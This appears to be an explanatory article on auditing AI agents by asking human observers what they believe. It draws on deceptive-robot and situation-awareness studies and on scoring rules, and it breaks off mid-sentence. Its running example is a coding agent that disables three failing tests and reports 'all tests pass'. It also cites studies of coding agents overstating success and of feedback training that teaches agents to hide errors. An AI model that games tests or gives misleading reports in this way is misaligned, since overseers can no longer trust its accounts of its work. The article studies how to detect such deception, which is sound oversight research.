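# Asking human observers what they believe, to detect false beliefs an AI has induced

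## What is measured, and why ask people at all

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. A coding agent, for instance, reads and edits files, runs commands, and then writes a report of what it did. The person who set the task seldom follows every step. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) points out that conventional code review shows a reviewer only the changed lines and the agent's own description of them. So people get much of what they believe about the work from the agent, and some of those beliefs can be false even if every sentence the agent wrote is true.

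One way to detect false beliefs an AI has induced is to ask people what they believe. An auditor who knows the facts (the *ground truth*) questions the people who watched the agent act or read its account (the *observers*), and compares their answers with the facts. The method is simple, but much of the research on misleading AI instead relies on the agent's statements or a mathematical estimate of what people will conclude.

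### Three disabled tests

Suppose a software project has 40 automated tests, short programs that each check one piece of the code, and three of them fail. A developer asks a coding agent to sort this out. The agent disables the three failing tests, runs the other 37, and reports "all tests pass", which is true of every test that ran. An auditor then asks observers how likely it is, from 0 to 1, that yesterday's 40 tests all still run. Those who read the report say 0.85 on average. A separate group, who saw a plain list of the agent's actions and no report, say 0.30. The truth is 0. (The case is invented, and so is every number in it.)

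To score an answer, write *p* for the probability an observer gives a statement and *t* for the statement's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The *belief error* is the distance between them, and squaring it makes confident mistakes weigh more:

belief error = |*p* − *t*|,  squared error = (*p* − *t*)²

The squared error of the average answer is 0.85² ≈ 0.72 for the report's readers and 0.30² = 0.09 for the list's readers, an eightfold difference. When readers disagree, averaging their individual squared errors instead gives a number that is larger by exactly the variance of their answers.

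The report also raised the belief by 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. An *induced false belief* is a false belief that the observer would not hold, or would hold less firmly, if the agent had behaved differently. The 0.55 estimates the difference in belief, provided the two groups were alike to begin with. The remaining 0.30 did not come from the report, because people who saw a list on which the agent disabled three tests still thought there was some chance that all 40 ran.

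The exact trick in the example looks uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories, each with a shortcut that makes the work look finished. Most of the fourteen agent configurations tested never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Each had only 12 runs, though, and an agent that cheated one time in five would still show a clean record about 7% of the time. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted deceptive behaviour in 2% to 22% of coding tasks, depending on the model, when the instructions were routine, and in 11% to 68% when pressure, incentives or other inducements were added to the same tasks.

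Milder forms of this trick are common in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real developers' sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also sorted 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated success, sometimes alongside work the agent had really done. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request the user cared about was unchanged.

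### Mistakes, induced beliefs and deception

An observer can be wrong without any help from the agent, for example by misunderstanding the line that records the disabled tests and answering 0.9. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect with no outward sign. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, and some misread evidence of them. They readily caught failures that were visible. Confidence ratings alone cannot show how much of the confident error came from the participants and how much from the agent's plausible-looking output, so separating the two requires a comparison with people who saw something else.

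Whether an induced false belief counts as deception is a separate question, and accounts differ on whether deception requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the case of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived Paul. Many others say that deception must be intentional, and use "mislead" as the broader term for causing false beliefs on purpose or by accident. Neither camp requires a false statement. Someone can deceive with a true remark chosen for its false implication and, on some accounts, by staying silent.

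Writing on AI is also divided over whether deception requires intent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) presents the standard definition of deception as requiring intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intent and counts behaviour as deception if it induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games contained no formal definition of deception.

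Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates why the choice matters with a hypothetical system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and stays silent, which looks exactly like deceit, even though nothing in the system selects silence for its effect on anyone.

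Asking observers works the same way under either definition. People who dealt with the coin-flipping trader would hold false beliefs on those occasions, and an auditor could find and measure them. The auditor would not learn from their answers what went on inside the system. This is a good reason to say that the method measures induced false beliefs, and to keep the word "deception" for an argument that needs more evidence. Legal tests for deception draw the line in yet other places.

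### Observer models, and what happens when they are wrong

An agent that is supposed not to mislead people needs a way to predict, before it acts, what they will believe when they see its action. Nobody can question an observer before every command, so designers usually write down an assumption about how people form beliefs from what they see, called the *observer model*.

Modelling an observer's beliefs predates today's language-model agents, and an agent can use it either to inform the observer or to deceive them. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) defines the observer's belief as the set of all situations consistent with what the observer has seen, and the agent plans its actions to produce a chosen belief. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) assumes that deceptiveness can't be meaningfully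 defined without a workable model of the observer. It models a person who expects the agent to take roughly the most efficient route to its goal, with one adjustable number for how much inefficiency that person expects.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a number can affect what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare samples of an agent's behaviour, and training pushes the agent towards what they prefer. In the paper's example, the agent has to install two graphics packages and can add a command that suppresses error messages. The human evaluator sees only the log. When the log doesn't mention the second package, the evaluator assigns some probability to the agent having tried, failed and hidden the error, and the rest to its never having tried. If the first probability is low enough, the evaluator prefers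 this log to one that shows an error message, and training teaches the agent to hide its failures. Whether the agent learns to be honest therefore depends on how suspicious the evaluator is, which the designers have to guess.

In the same paper, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in what the training process infers about people's goals, provided the feedback contains enough information to identify those goals. A slightly wrong model of the observer is therefore probably tolerable. The concern is a grossly wrong model, which is easy to build.

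In the example of the 40 tests, suppose the designers forbid the agent to finish a task in a way that would leave the observer with a belief error above 0.1. They built their observer model on the assumption that people read the full log, which records that the agent disabled three tests. Anyone who read that line would know that the 40 tests do not all run, so the model predicts a belief of 0 and an error of 0, and the agent is allowed to report "all tests pass". In fact, the observers read only the summary, and their belief is 0.85. The problem goes undetected because the rule is checked only against predicted beliefs, so the agent can repeatedly defeat the rule's purpose and still be recorded as fully compliant.

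The designers could try to correct the model. If they learn that one observer in four opens the log, their new prediction for the average belief is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64, which is far better than 0. They are still assuming that everybody who opens the log takes it in. If log readers do no better than the people who saw the plain list, the average is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.71. Both corrections rely on numbers that came from asking people, 0.85 in the first and both 0.85 and 0.30 in the second.

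Real observers seem to differ from the ideal reader in both ways. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely followed an agent's action log or reasoning while it worked, and relied on the final output. They were experienced users, and 12 of them worked at the same company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of surveyed software practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip reading an agent's reasoning because they lack time, are tired, or have too much to read. Observers also seem to miss things in what they do read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes participants who missed small errors with large consequences even with the agent's steps on screen. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully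 improve their accuracy.

Designers could try to build a better model of what people believe instead of asking them. Lang and Forré (2025) want to do this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, but they acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features by which people judge an agent's behaviour. They therefore aim for models flexible enough to include the true one among the possibilities. One of their motivating cases is an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A model of what an ideal viewer infers from the video could easily leave out this mistake.

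### What the cheaper substitutes miss

Questioning people is slow and costs money, so researchers mostly use other methods. The advantage of predicting beliefs from an observer model is that the agent can do it before acting, but any error in the model also becomes an error in the measurement.

A newer option is to have a language model play the observer. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate a listener's beliefs. The resulting "belief misalignment" score had a correlation of 0.788 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.609 for a count of falsehoods. This is decent evidence that beliefs are the right thing to measure, but weaker evidence that the simulated beliefs match those people would have had, because the 20 human raters judged how deceptive the dialogues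 were and never reported their own beliefs as listeners.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a language model in place of a human reader on 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and the model, given the report alone, could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log. This method is sensible for measuring what a report contains, but the model was instructed not to pad its list with actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. Human readers do fill in such actions, for example by inferring from "all tests pass" that all 40 tests ran, so a simulated reader that refrains from doing so will never reproduce that false belief.

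The third substitute leaves observers out and checks the agent's statements against the record. This now works well, but results depend heavily on the checker. Yang and colleagues built a detector that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in natural reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded a sample of 99 claims by hand and marked 63 as unsupported, but their model accepted 37 of those 63. A strict checker might well flag "all tests pass", since Yang and colleagues count claims that go beyond the evidence as unfaithful, along with false ones.

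Even a perfect checker would assess only the report, not its effect on readers. The deception score that Xu and colleagues use has the same gap because it is calculated from the task and the agent's outputs and actions, not from anyone's beliefs. A developer who has learned to ignore the word "Done" is not harmed by a false one, while another may read an accurate report and conclude something false from what it leaves out. These cases can be distinguished only by measuring what readers believe, which also shows how many are wrong and how firmly they hold their false beliefs.

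The substitutes are still useful because they are practical to run on every task, while asking people is not. It probably makes sense to screen with the substitutes and question people often enough to know how far the substitutes can be trusted. Direct questions have faults too. People can answer carelessly or strategically, the question can put an idea into their heads, and what they say may differ from the belief that best explains what they do.

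A *belief audit* is a procedure meant to limit those faults. The auditor first picks a statement that matters and that the records can show to be true or false. "Do the tests pass?" would be a poor choice for the coding agent, because "yes" is true of every test that ran but does not reveal that three were disabled. The auditor then draws observers at random, sets up a comparison group who did not see the behaviour under test, and decides when to ask the question. Everyone gives a probability that the statement is true, ideally under a payment scheme that rewards honest answers. The auditor computes each person's belief error against the ground truth and compares the two groups to see how much error the agent's behaviour added. Before blaming the agent, the auditor checks whether the asking itself shifted the answers, whether people act on what they said, and whether the gap is larger than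 chance would produce with that many respondents. These checks should come before any argument about whether the agent deceived anyone and what its operators should change.

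## What observers are asked, and at what moment

In the example of the 40 tests, readers of the coding agent's report gave a probability of 0.85 to the statement that yesterday's tests all still run. That number depends on exactly what the auditor asked and when. If the auditor had asked an hour later, some readers might have opened the log by then, and the agent would have looked less misleading.

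Researchers in robotics and automation have had to decide what to ask observers and when. Roboticists have shown people robots that move in ways designed to mislead them. Automation researchers have questioned pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators during simulated work.

### Stopping the video

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, planned movements in which a robot goes for one object while the person watching believes it is going for another. Their observer model assumes that people expect efficient movement. For each candidate goal G, it compares the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, with the cheapest path from the start:

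P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost so far − cheapest remaining cost to G) / exp(−cheapest cost from start to G)

G gets a low probability if reaching it this way would have been a long detour. The planner searches for the path that minimizes the true goal's probability, summed over the whole movement.

The model predicts a belief for every instant, so testing it means asking people what they believe partway through. In Study 2, Dragan and colleagues used videos of a disc moving across a screen towards one of two goals. The disc followed one of four paths: one from the planner, one drawn by a novice, one drawn by a professional animator, and a straight line. They cut each video near the start, in the middle or near the end, which made 12 clips. They recruited 240 people online and kept the 234 who passed a control question. Each person saw a single clip, said which goal the disc was heading for,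 and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Showing one clip per person requires many participants, but it prevents an answer about the start from influencing a later answer about the middle.

All three deceptive paths misled more people than the straight line did, but their ranking depended on when viewers were asked. In the middle, all three worked very well. Near the start, viewers of the animator's path tended to name the true goal, because the disc seemed to be veering back towards it. Near the end, 65% of the people who saw the planner's path named the true goal, while the novice's path, which hovered around the wrong goal, was still misleading people. An auditor who asked only in the middle would have seen little difference between the three.

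For a coding agent, the most useful moment is usually just before the observer does something that is hard to undo, such as approving a change. A false belief that the agent's final report corrects may do no harm if nobody acted on it in the meantime. When the observer could step in at any point, the auditor needs answers from several moments and a rule for combining them. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, define such a rule for a robot that wants to inform some observers and mislead others. They weight the error at each time *t* by the time remaining, *T* − *t*. In a version for a few separate questions,

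weighted error = Σ (1 − *p*ₜ)(*T* − *t*) / Σ (*T* − *t*)

where *p*ₜ is the probability the observer gives the true goal at time *t*. Yammanuru and colleagues take this probability from an observer model, but an auditor could use people's answers. Suppose the errors are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through. The weighted error is 0.67, against a plain average of 0.53. Counting early errors more heavily makes sense if early intervention is worth more. It would be the wrong rule for a developer who looks only at the end.

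### Where people departed from the observer model

Study 3 by Dragan and colleagues compared three strategies at six cut points. The disc could exaggerate its movement towards the wrong goal, switch back and forth between the goals, or stay ambiguous by keeping to the middle. The researchers recruited 360 people and kept 313. Exaggeration misled the most people, as the model predicted.

The model predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. Exaggerated and ambiguous paths misled more people than it predicted, and switching paths misled fewer. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the choice of cut points explains the result for switching, which is plausible because the evidence on that path keeps reversing. Viewers also read the switching path differently, some going by the disc's last movement and others by the side where it had spent more time.

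The ambiguous path is the most useful case for an auditor. The planner generated it to keep the two goals equally likely, so a model observer's probability for each goal stays near 0.5 until the end. Many viewers were rightly unsure, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle.

An average could hide this. If half the viewers give the true goal 0.95 and half give it 0.05, the average is 0.5, as the model predicts. But the mean squared error is 0.45, compared with 0.25 if everyone had answered 0.5. An auditor should look at the spread of the answers as well as their average.

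In Study 4 the researchers moved to a real robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, with 120 people, two motions and three cut points. The deceptive motion again misled far more people than the direct one. Viewers' comments suggest why the false belief lasted. When the arm began to turn towards its true target, some viewers explained away the turn, and one thought the arm was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". A few others guessed the true bottle from the start, but because of false ideas about how the arm moves. Anyone who asked only about the bottle would count these people as well informed.

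Study 6 asked about the robot's intentions. Twelve people played a game in which they had to predict which bottle the robot would grab and take it before the robot did. After two straightforward practice rounds, the robot made a deceptive movement. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose, and five thought the deception was unintentional. Three of those five attributed the movement to the mechanics of the arm, and the other two thought a programmer had made the motion by hand. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common each reaction is. But all of them saw a motion that a planner had designed to mislead, so asking "Did the agent try to mislead you?" is a poor way to find out whether it did. The question is even less useful for people whose false belief has never been corrected, since they have no reason to say yes.

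The effect of a deceptive movement also depends on how often the observer has seen the robot before. In Study 7, 51 people (of 60 recruited) watched six movements. Each time, they answered at the midpoint and then saw where the disc really went. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than constant exaggeration, whose viewers had started to expect the trick. New and experienced users of a coding agent could differ in the same way, so an auditor should record how long each observer has worked with it. However, the people in this study learned the truth after every round, and a developer who never discovers the disabled tests would get no such feedback.

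### Later studies of deceptive planners

Later work on deceptive planning often replaces the human observer with a calculation, like the path-planning model described earlier. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the observer is a neural network that receives the first 40% to 60% of each path and estimates the probability of every goal. Much like the people in Study 7, it keeps learning as the agent repeats the task, but it may make different mistakes from theirs.

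In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) compared their planner, which handles actions with uncertain outcomes, with the shortest path, Dragan's planner, and a rule of thumb that visits the wrong goal first. In their first study, 320 people each saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of a path across a small grid and guessed which of two goals it led to. The new planner produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as Dragan's planner.

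The cut again made a large difference. Viewers of the path from Dragan's planner identified the true goal with high confidence after the 25% mark, while the new planner and the rule of thumb kept misleading people up to the halfway mark. (The published test statistics for this study fit three methods and 240 people better than four and 320. The researchers may have left the shortest path out of the test, or there may be an error in the write-up.)

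The second study had 240 participants, four possible goals and three planners. Participants named the most likely goal and rated their confidence, and this time they also named the second most likely goal. The new planner and Dragan's did not differ significantly on the first two measures, but they did differ on how often people left the true goal out of both guesses. People who saw the path from Dragan's planner often named the true goal second, while those who saw the new planner's path mostly did not name it at all.

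The usual question alone would have made the two paths look equally deceptive. Two observers might both give the wrong goal a probability of 0.5, while one gives the true goal 0.45 and the other gives it 0.02. Both would name the same goal with the same confidence, but their belief errors about the true goal would be 0.55 and 0.98, and the first observer would be much closer to identifying it. Asking for a probability for every goal would show this difference directly.

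### Freezing the task

Automation researchers study a broader subject called *situation awareness*, which covers what people notice about a situation, what they think it means, and what they expect to happen next. The best-known way to measure it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Mica Endsley, who developed it, sets out the procedure in a conference volume, Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). SAGAT consists of freeze probes, which are questions put to an observer while the task is paused and the display hidden. It works like this:

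1. The researchers analyse the job and list everything the operator needs to know. They turn the list into a large set of questions.
2. Participants practise answering, usually three to five times, and learn that the task comes first and the questions second.
3. The simulation stops at a random moment, but not in the first three to five minutes and never twice within a minute.
4. The screens go blank, and participants may not talk to each other.
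5. A computer draws some of the questions at random. Participants give their best guess, with no penalty for guessing, and may skip a question if they don't feel able to guess.
6. After a fixed time, often about two minutes, the task resumes whether or not they have finished.
7. The researchers compare each answer with the simulator's record and mark it correct if it falls within a set margin, such as 10 miles per hour for speed. For questions the simulator can't settle, an expert with full information supplies the answer.

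The timing and the questions are both random so that participants can't prepare for them. Endsley found that participants work out when the stops will come if the stops follow particular events. People can also shift their attention to whatever they expect to be asked about, which looks like better awareness but takes attention away from other things. Hiding the display makes people answer from what they already believe.

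Most of this transfers easily to a coding agent. The auditor lets a developer read the agent's report, hides the report and the log, and asks about the tests. Pausing is also simpler than in many jobs, because a coding agent can wait while the developer answers. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review of 17 measures by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, lists the need for a simulation as one of the main limitations of freeze probes, since nobody can freeze a real battle or flight.

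SAGAT counts a skipped question as wrong, which is reasonable for measuring what an operator knows but not for detecting false beliefs. A developer who has no idea whether the tests run is uninformed, but does not hold a false belief. An audit that scored both the same way would count developers' ignorance against the agent, as well as their false beliefs.

The alternative that doesn't pause the task is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic controllers. The controller keeps working with the display in view. The telephone rings, and the researcher asks something like which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up the phone indicates how busy they are, and the time they take to answer correctly indicates awareness, because a controller who already knows the answer doesn't need to search the display.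 The method is appealing partly because taking controllers away from their screens might disturb their work.

In a pilot study in Garland and Endsley's volume, Durso and colleagues questioned three chess players of different strength, both with the board in view and after the pieces had disappeared. With the board in view, nearly all the answers were right and the players differed only in speed, with the strongest answering fastest. Once the pieces had disappeared, the players differed in how many answers they got right, but the differences were less clear. In both conditions, questions about what would happen next were among the best at distinguishing the players. With only three players, this is weak evidence about which questions work.

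With SPAM, if the log stays in view, a developer who believed all 40 tests ran might look, find the three disabled ones and answer 0. The answer would be accurate, and only a slow response, if anything, would reveal the false belief the developer held a minute earlier. A freeze probe would have detected that belief. SPAM is better suited to finding out how easily people could correct themselves if prompted to check.

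### Asking afterwards instead

Questioning people after a task is easier than pausing the task to question them. *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, tested whether the two methods give the same result. Twenty students used incoming reports to mark up a map of a simulated battlefield. At random points, the researchers froze the task, blanked the screens and asked about facts such as the number and location of fires. Afterwards, the students rated their own awareness on a standard questionnaire and answered interview questions about their decisions. The researchers scored the interview answers against an expert's account.

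Scores on the freeze probes correlated at 0.66 with the accuracy of the finished maps. Neither the self-ratings nor the interview scores correlated significantly with accuracy, and no two of the three measures correlated significantly with each other.

The result supports freeze probes, but with only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. Even a correlation of 0.4 between two measures would not have been significant. The probes also asked about many of the things that students had to mark on the map, so some agreement was to be expected. Earlier findings are mixed. Salmon and colleagues describe a study of air traffic controllers in which total freeze-probe scores did not correlate significantly with performance, though they did detect a change of display that self-ratings and questions asked without pausing the task missed.

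The failure of the self-ratings is easier to generalise. The questionnaire had people rate things such as their concentration and their understanding of the situation, and none of its questions were about a particular fire. Someone with an induced false belief feels well informed. The developer who read "all tests pass" would give a high rating to "How well do you understand what the agent did?", and the audit would record a success.

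### Choosing the words

Dragan and Savas both asked people to pick an answer and then rate their confidence. Dragan and colleagues combined these into one score by counting confidence as positive when the answer was wrong and negative when it was right. On that scale, two people who are almost undecided but lean in opposite directions score +1 and −1, which puts them as far apart as two people who are both wrong with confidence 5 and 7.

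*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (2022) uses a different formula for a task in which people try to identify two goals. A person scores their full confidence rating if both goals are right, half of it if one is right, and the negative of it if neither is. Someone who gets one goal right with a confidence of 5 therefore scores 2.5, which is more than the 2 scored by someone who gets both right with a confidence of 2.

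Asking for a probability avoids these conversions and gives the belief error directly. It also shows how far a belief moved, which a yes or no can hide or exaggerate. If an agent's report moves a reader from 0.55 to 0.95, the reader says "yes" both times, but a move from 0.45 to 0.55 turns a "no" into a "yes". Many people rarely express beliefs as numbers, though, and some say 0.5 when they mean that they have no idea. So the auditor should explain the scale, give a practice question with a known answer, and offer "I don't know" as a separate option. The auditor can also ask people who choose "I don't know" for a best guess, so that they don't choose it to save effort, and analyse these guesses separately. Whether people report their real probabilities also depends on what the payment scheme rewards.

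Without a "don't know" option, some people will form a belief on the spot to answer the question. A developer who never thought about whether yesterday's tests all still run can still give a number when asked. This may partly explain the confident answers about the ambiguous path, because the question required viewers to name a goal. Such answers are hard to distinguish from beliefs people already held, but asking an open question first can help. The auditor might ask "What is the state of the test suite now?" and only then ask for the probability that all 40 tests run. A reader who writes "everything is running and passing" probably held the false belief already, while one who writes "fixed, I think" and then gives a probability of 0.8 may not have.

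The order of the questions matters because a specific question gives information away. "How likely is it that all 40 of yesterday's tests still run?" suggests that some may not, so nobody who has read it can answer the open question without that hint. "Did you notice that the agent disabled some tests?" is worse because it tells people the fact before the audit can find out whether they knew it. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø use more neutral wording in their questionnaire for nuclear control rooms, also in Garland and Endsley's volume. They ask, without hinting at an answer, how the level in a tank has changed compared with the recent past, and the operator chooses "increase", "same" or "decrease".

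The introduction to an audit can be leading too. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* describes a user study in which one group of participants knew that the paths might be deceptive and the other learned this only afterwards. An auditor who announces a check for misleading reports warns every observer, as the first group was warned, but real users of a coding agent have usually had no such warning. The auditor could instead say "We want to know what people take away from these reports", which is honest and reveals less about what the audit is checking.

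Answers to even neutral questions can be misread if every question has the same correct answer. If every statement in the audit is false, a suspicious person who answers 0.1 throughout will look well informed, and a trusting person who answers 0.9 throughout will look deceived, even if neither has read anything. Including true statements makes both habits detectable. Collier and Follesø sort answers into four kinds: changes the operator reported, changes the operator missed, correct reports of no change, and false alarms. From these they calculate how well an operator can tell change from no change, separately from any general tendency to report changes. An auditor of the coding agent could add a true statement ("The agent ran at least 30 tests") and a false one that the report gives no reason to believe ("The agent deleted the test folder").

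Questions that check attention need more care. Dragan and colleagues dropped 13% of the people in Study 3 and 15% in Study 7 for failing a control question. Excluding them is sensible in an experiment on how people read motion. But in an audit of a deployed agent, inattentive people are part of the population the agent affects, and they may be the easiest to mislead, so it would be better to report the audit's results both with and without them.

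Observers in the robot studies mostly answered questions about the agent's goal, while the question about the 40 tests is about the state of the world. A robot's programmed target is on record, but a language-model agent's goal usually isn't, so an auditor who asks "Was the agent trying to fix the code or to make the failures disappear?" has no ground truth to compare the answers with. The auditor can often ask for a prediction instead, such as "Will the three failing tests be running again when the agent finishes?" Observers have to use their beliefs about the agent's aims to answer, and the auditor can later check their predictions against the log.

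### The beliefs nobody asks about

Every method so far can find only the false beliefs that the questions touch. Suppose a coding agent's report could create any of 50 false beliefs, about tests, deleted files, permissions, costs and so on, and an observer has time for five questions. If the auditor draws the five at random and the agent has induced one false belief, the chance that the observer gets the relevant question is

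5 / 50 = 10%.

This is the audit's highest possible chance of detecting a false belief with one observer. If only 70% of misled people give an answer that reveals their mistake, the chance falls to 7%. An agent that induces three false beliefs is easier to catch, but the chance that at least one of them is among the five asked about is still only 28%.

Using more observers helps, especially if the auditor divides the questions among them. If ten observers all hold the false belief and each independently gets a random five of the 50 questions, the chance that at least one of them gets the question about that belief is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. If the auditor divides up the 50 questions so that no two observers get the same one, the chance is 100%. However, each question then gets only one answer, which is enough to raise a suspicion but not to measure an effect.

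The nuclear control room questionnaire had the same problem. It had 105 questions, covering 35 measurements in the past, present and future, and operators answered 12 at each freeze. Any given question therefore had about an 11% chance of appearing at each freeze. In one scenario with 13 freezes, it would have had about a 79% chance of appearing at least once if the draws were independent. To improve on pure chance, Collier and Follesø spread each draw evenly over the parts of the plant and the three time frames. A developer reading a single report can be questioned only once, or perhaps twice.

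An auditor could instead always ask about the five most harmful possibilities. This is efficient if the auditor has guessed correctly, but it misses everything else, and both people and agents can learn a fixed list. When some questions must always appear, Endsley advises adding a random selection from the full set. With three fixed questions and two random ones, each of the other 47 beliefs has about a 4% chance of coming up for any one observer, which is low but adds up over many audits.

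None of these schemes can detect a false belief that is missing from the list. Salmon and colleagues conclude that freeze probes work best when the analyst can say beforehand what people ought to know, and an auditor looking for unfamiliar kinds of misleading behaviour often can't. A broader question, such as "Has the agent changed anything that you would want to undo?", could bring up disabled tests, deleted files or loosened permissions, though the answers are harder to score. Collier and Follesø also asked operators free-response questions at every freeze about how they saw the situation in relation to their goals. They left the answers out of the score and used them to interpret the rest. An auditor could do the same and turn any surprising false belief into a scored question for the next group of observers.

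## Paying for honest answers with scoring rules

Suppose a developer has read "all tests pass" and privately puts a probability of 0.85 on all 40 tests still running. The developer may give the auditor a different number. One who wants to seem careful might say 0.6, one who recommended the agent to the team might say 1, and one in a hurry might leave the slider at 0.5. Economists try to prevent this by paying people for their answers, using formulas that make honesty earn the most.

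The obvious formula, paying $10 minus $10 times the belief error, rewards people for exaggerating their confidence. A developer who reports *q* gets $10 × *q* if all 40 tests run and $10 × (1 − *q*) if they don't. For someone whose real belief is 0.85, an honest report is worth $7.45 on average (0.85 × $8.50 + 0.15 × $1.50), while a report of 1 is worth $8.50. Anyone who leans towards "yes" earns most by claiming to be certain, so the audit would record confident errors from people who were less than certain. People do seem to respond to this incentive. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) describes an experiment by Palfrey and Wang in which observers predicted other people's moves in a game. Observers paid by this formula, known as the linear rule, made the most extreme predictions.

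### Why squaring the error works

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which reporting one's true probability maximizes the expected payment. The best-known one penalizes the squared error, and goes back to a 1950 proposal by Brier for getting honest forecasts out of weather forecasters. Many economists now use a version that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, which Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, gave its name. A person who reports *q* wins the prize with probability

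1 − (1 − *q*)² if the statement is true, and 1 − *q*² if it is false.

Write *p* for the probability the person really holds. As they see it, their overall chance of winning is

W(*q*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

Raising the report a little helps if the statement is true and hurts if it is false. The net effect is the slope of W:

W′(*q*) = 2*p*(1 − *q*) − 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*p* − *q*)

The slope is positive while the report is below the real belief and negative once it is above, so the chance of winning peaks at *q* = *p*. At the peak it equals 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), and any other report lowers it by exactly (*p* − *q*)². For a developer whose real belief is 0.85, the numbers are:

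| Report | Chance of winning if all 40 tests run | Chance of winning if they don't | Overall chance, given a belief of 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 97.75% | 27.75% | 87.25% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An honest answer pays best, but only slightly. Someone who believes 0.85 and reports 0.7 lowers their chance of winning the prize by 2.25 percentage points, which is 18 cents on average if the prize is $8. Switching to another formula is unlikely to help much. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) prove that any other reasonably smooth proper rule with the same smallest and largest payments punishes small misreports less than the quadratic rule does, at least around some beliefs.

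The main alternative is the logarithmic rule, which gives a score of ln *q* if the statement is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. The expected score has slope *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is also zero at *q* = *p*, so this rule is proper too. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the quadratic rule. If the statement is false, raising the report from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.018 to the quadratic penalty and 2.3 to the logarithmic one. A report of 1 on a false statement scores minus infinity under the logarithmic rule.

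The logarithmic rule can call for an infinite fine, which no auditor can collect, and Schlag and colleagues point out that capping the penalty makes the rule no longer strictly proper. Healy notes in *ExpEcon Methods* that the unbounded score also can't be converted into chances of winning a prize. In an audit, the rule may also discourage people from giving the very high answers the auditor most needs to hear. In Palfrey and Wang's experiment, predictions under the logarithmic rule stayed closer to 50% than those under the quadratic rule.

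### Paying in money and paying in chances

The older way to use the quadratic rule is to pay money directly, say $10 minus $10 times the squared error. An honest report of 0.85 then earns $9.78 if all 40 tests run and $2.78 if they don't. Many people would like to narrow that gap. By reporting 0.78, they would earn $9.52 or $3.92, giving up 26 cents in the likely case to gain $1.14 in the unlikely one. This would lower their average payment by about 5 cents.

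Economists call people who accept a lower average payment for less variation *risk-averse*. Schotter and Trevino give a formula for how far such people bend their reports. Leaving out the part that deals with people who misjudge probabilities, it is

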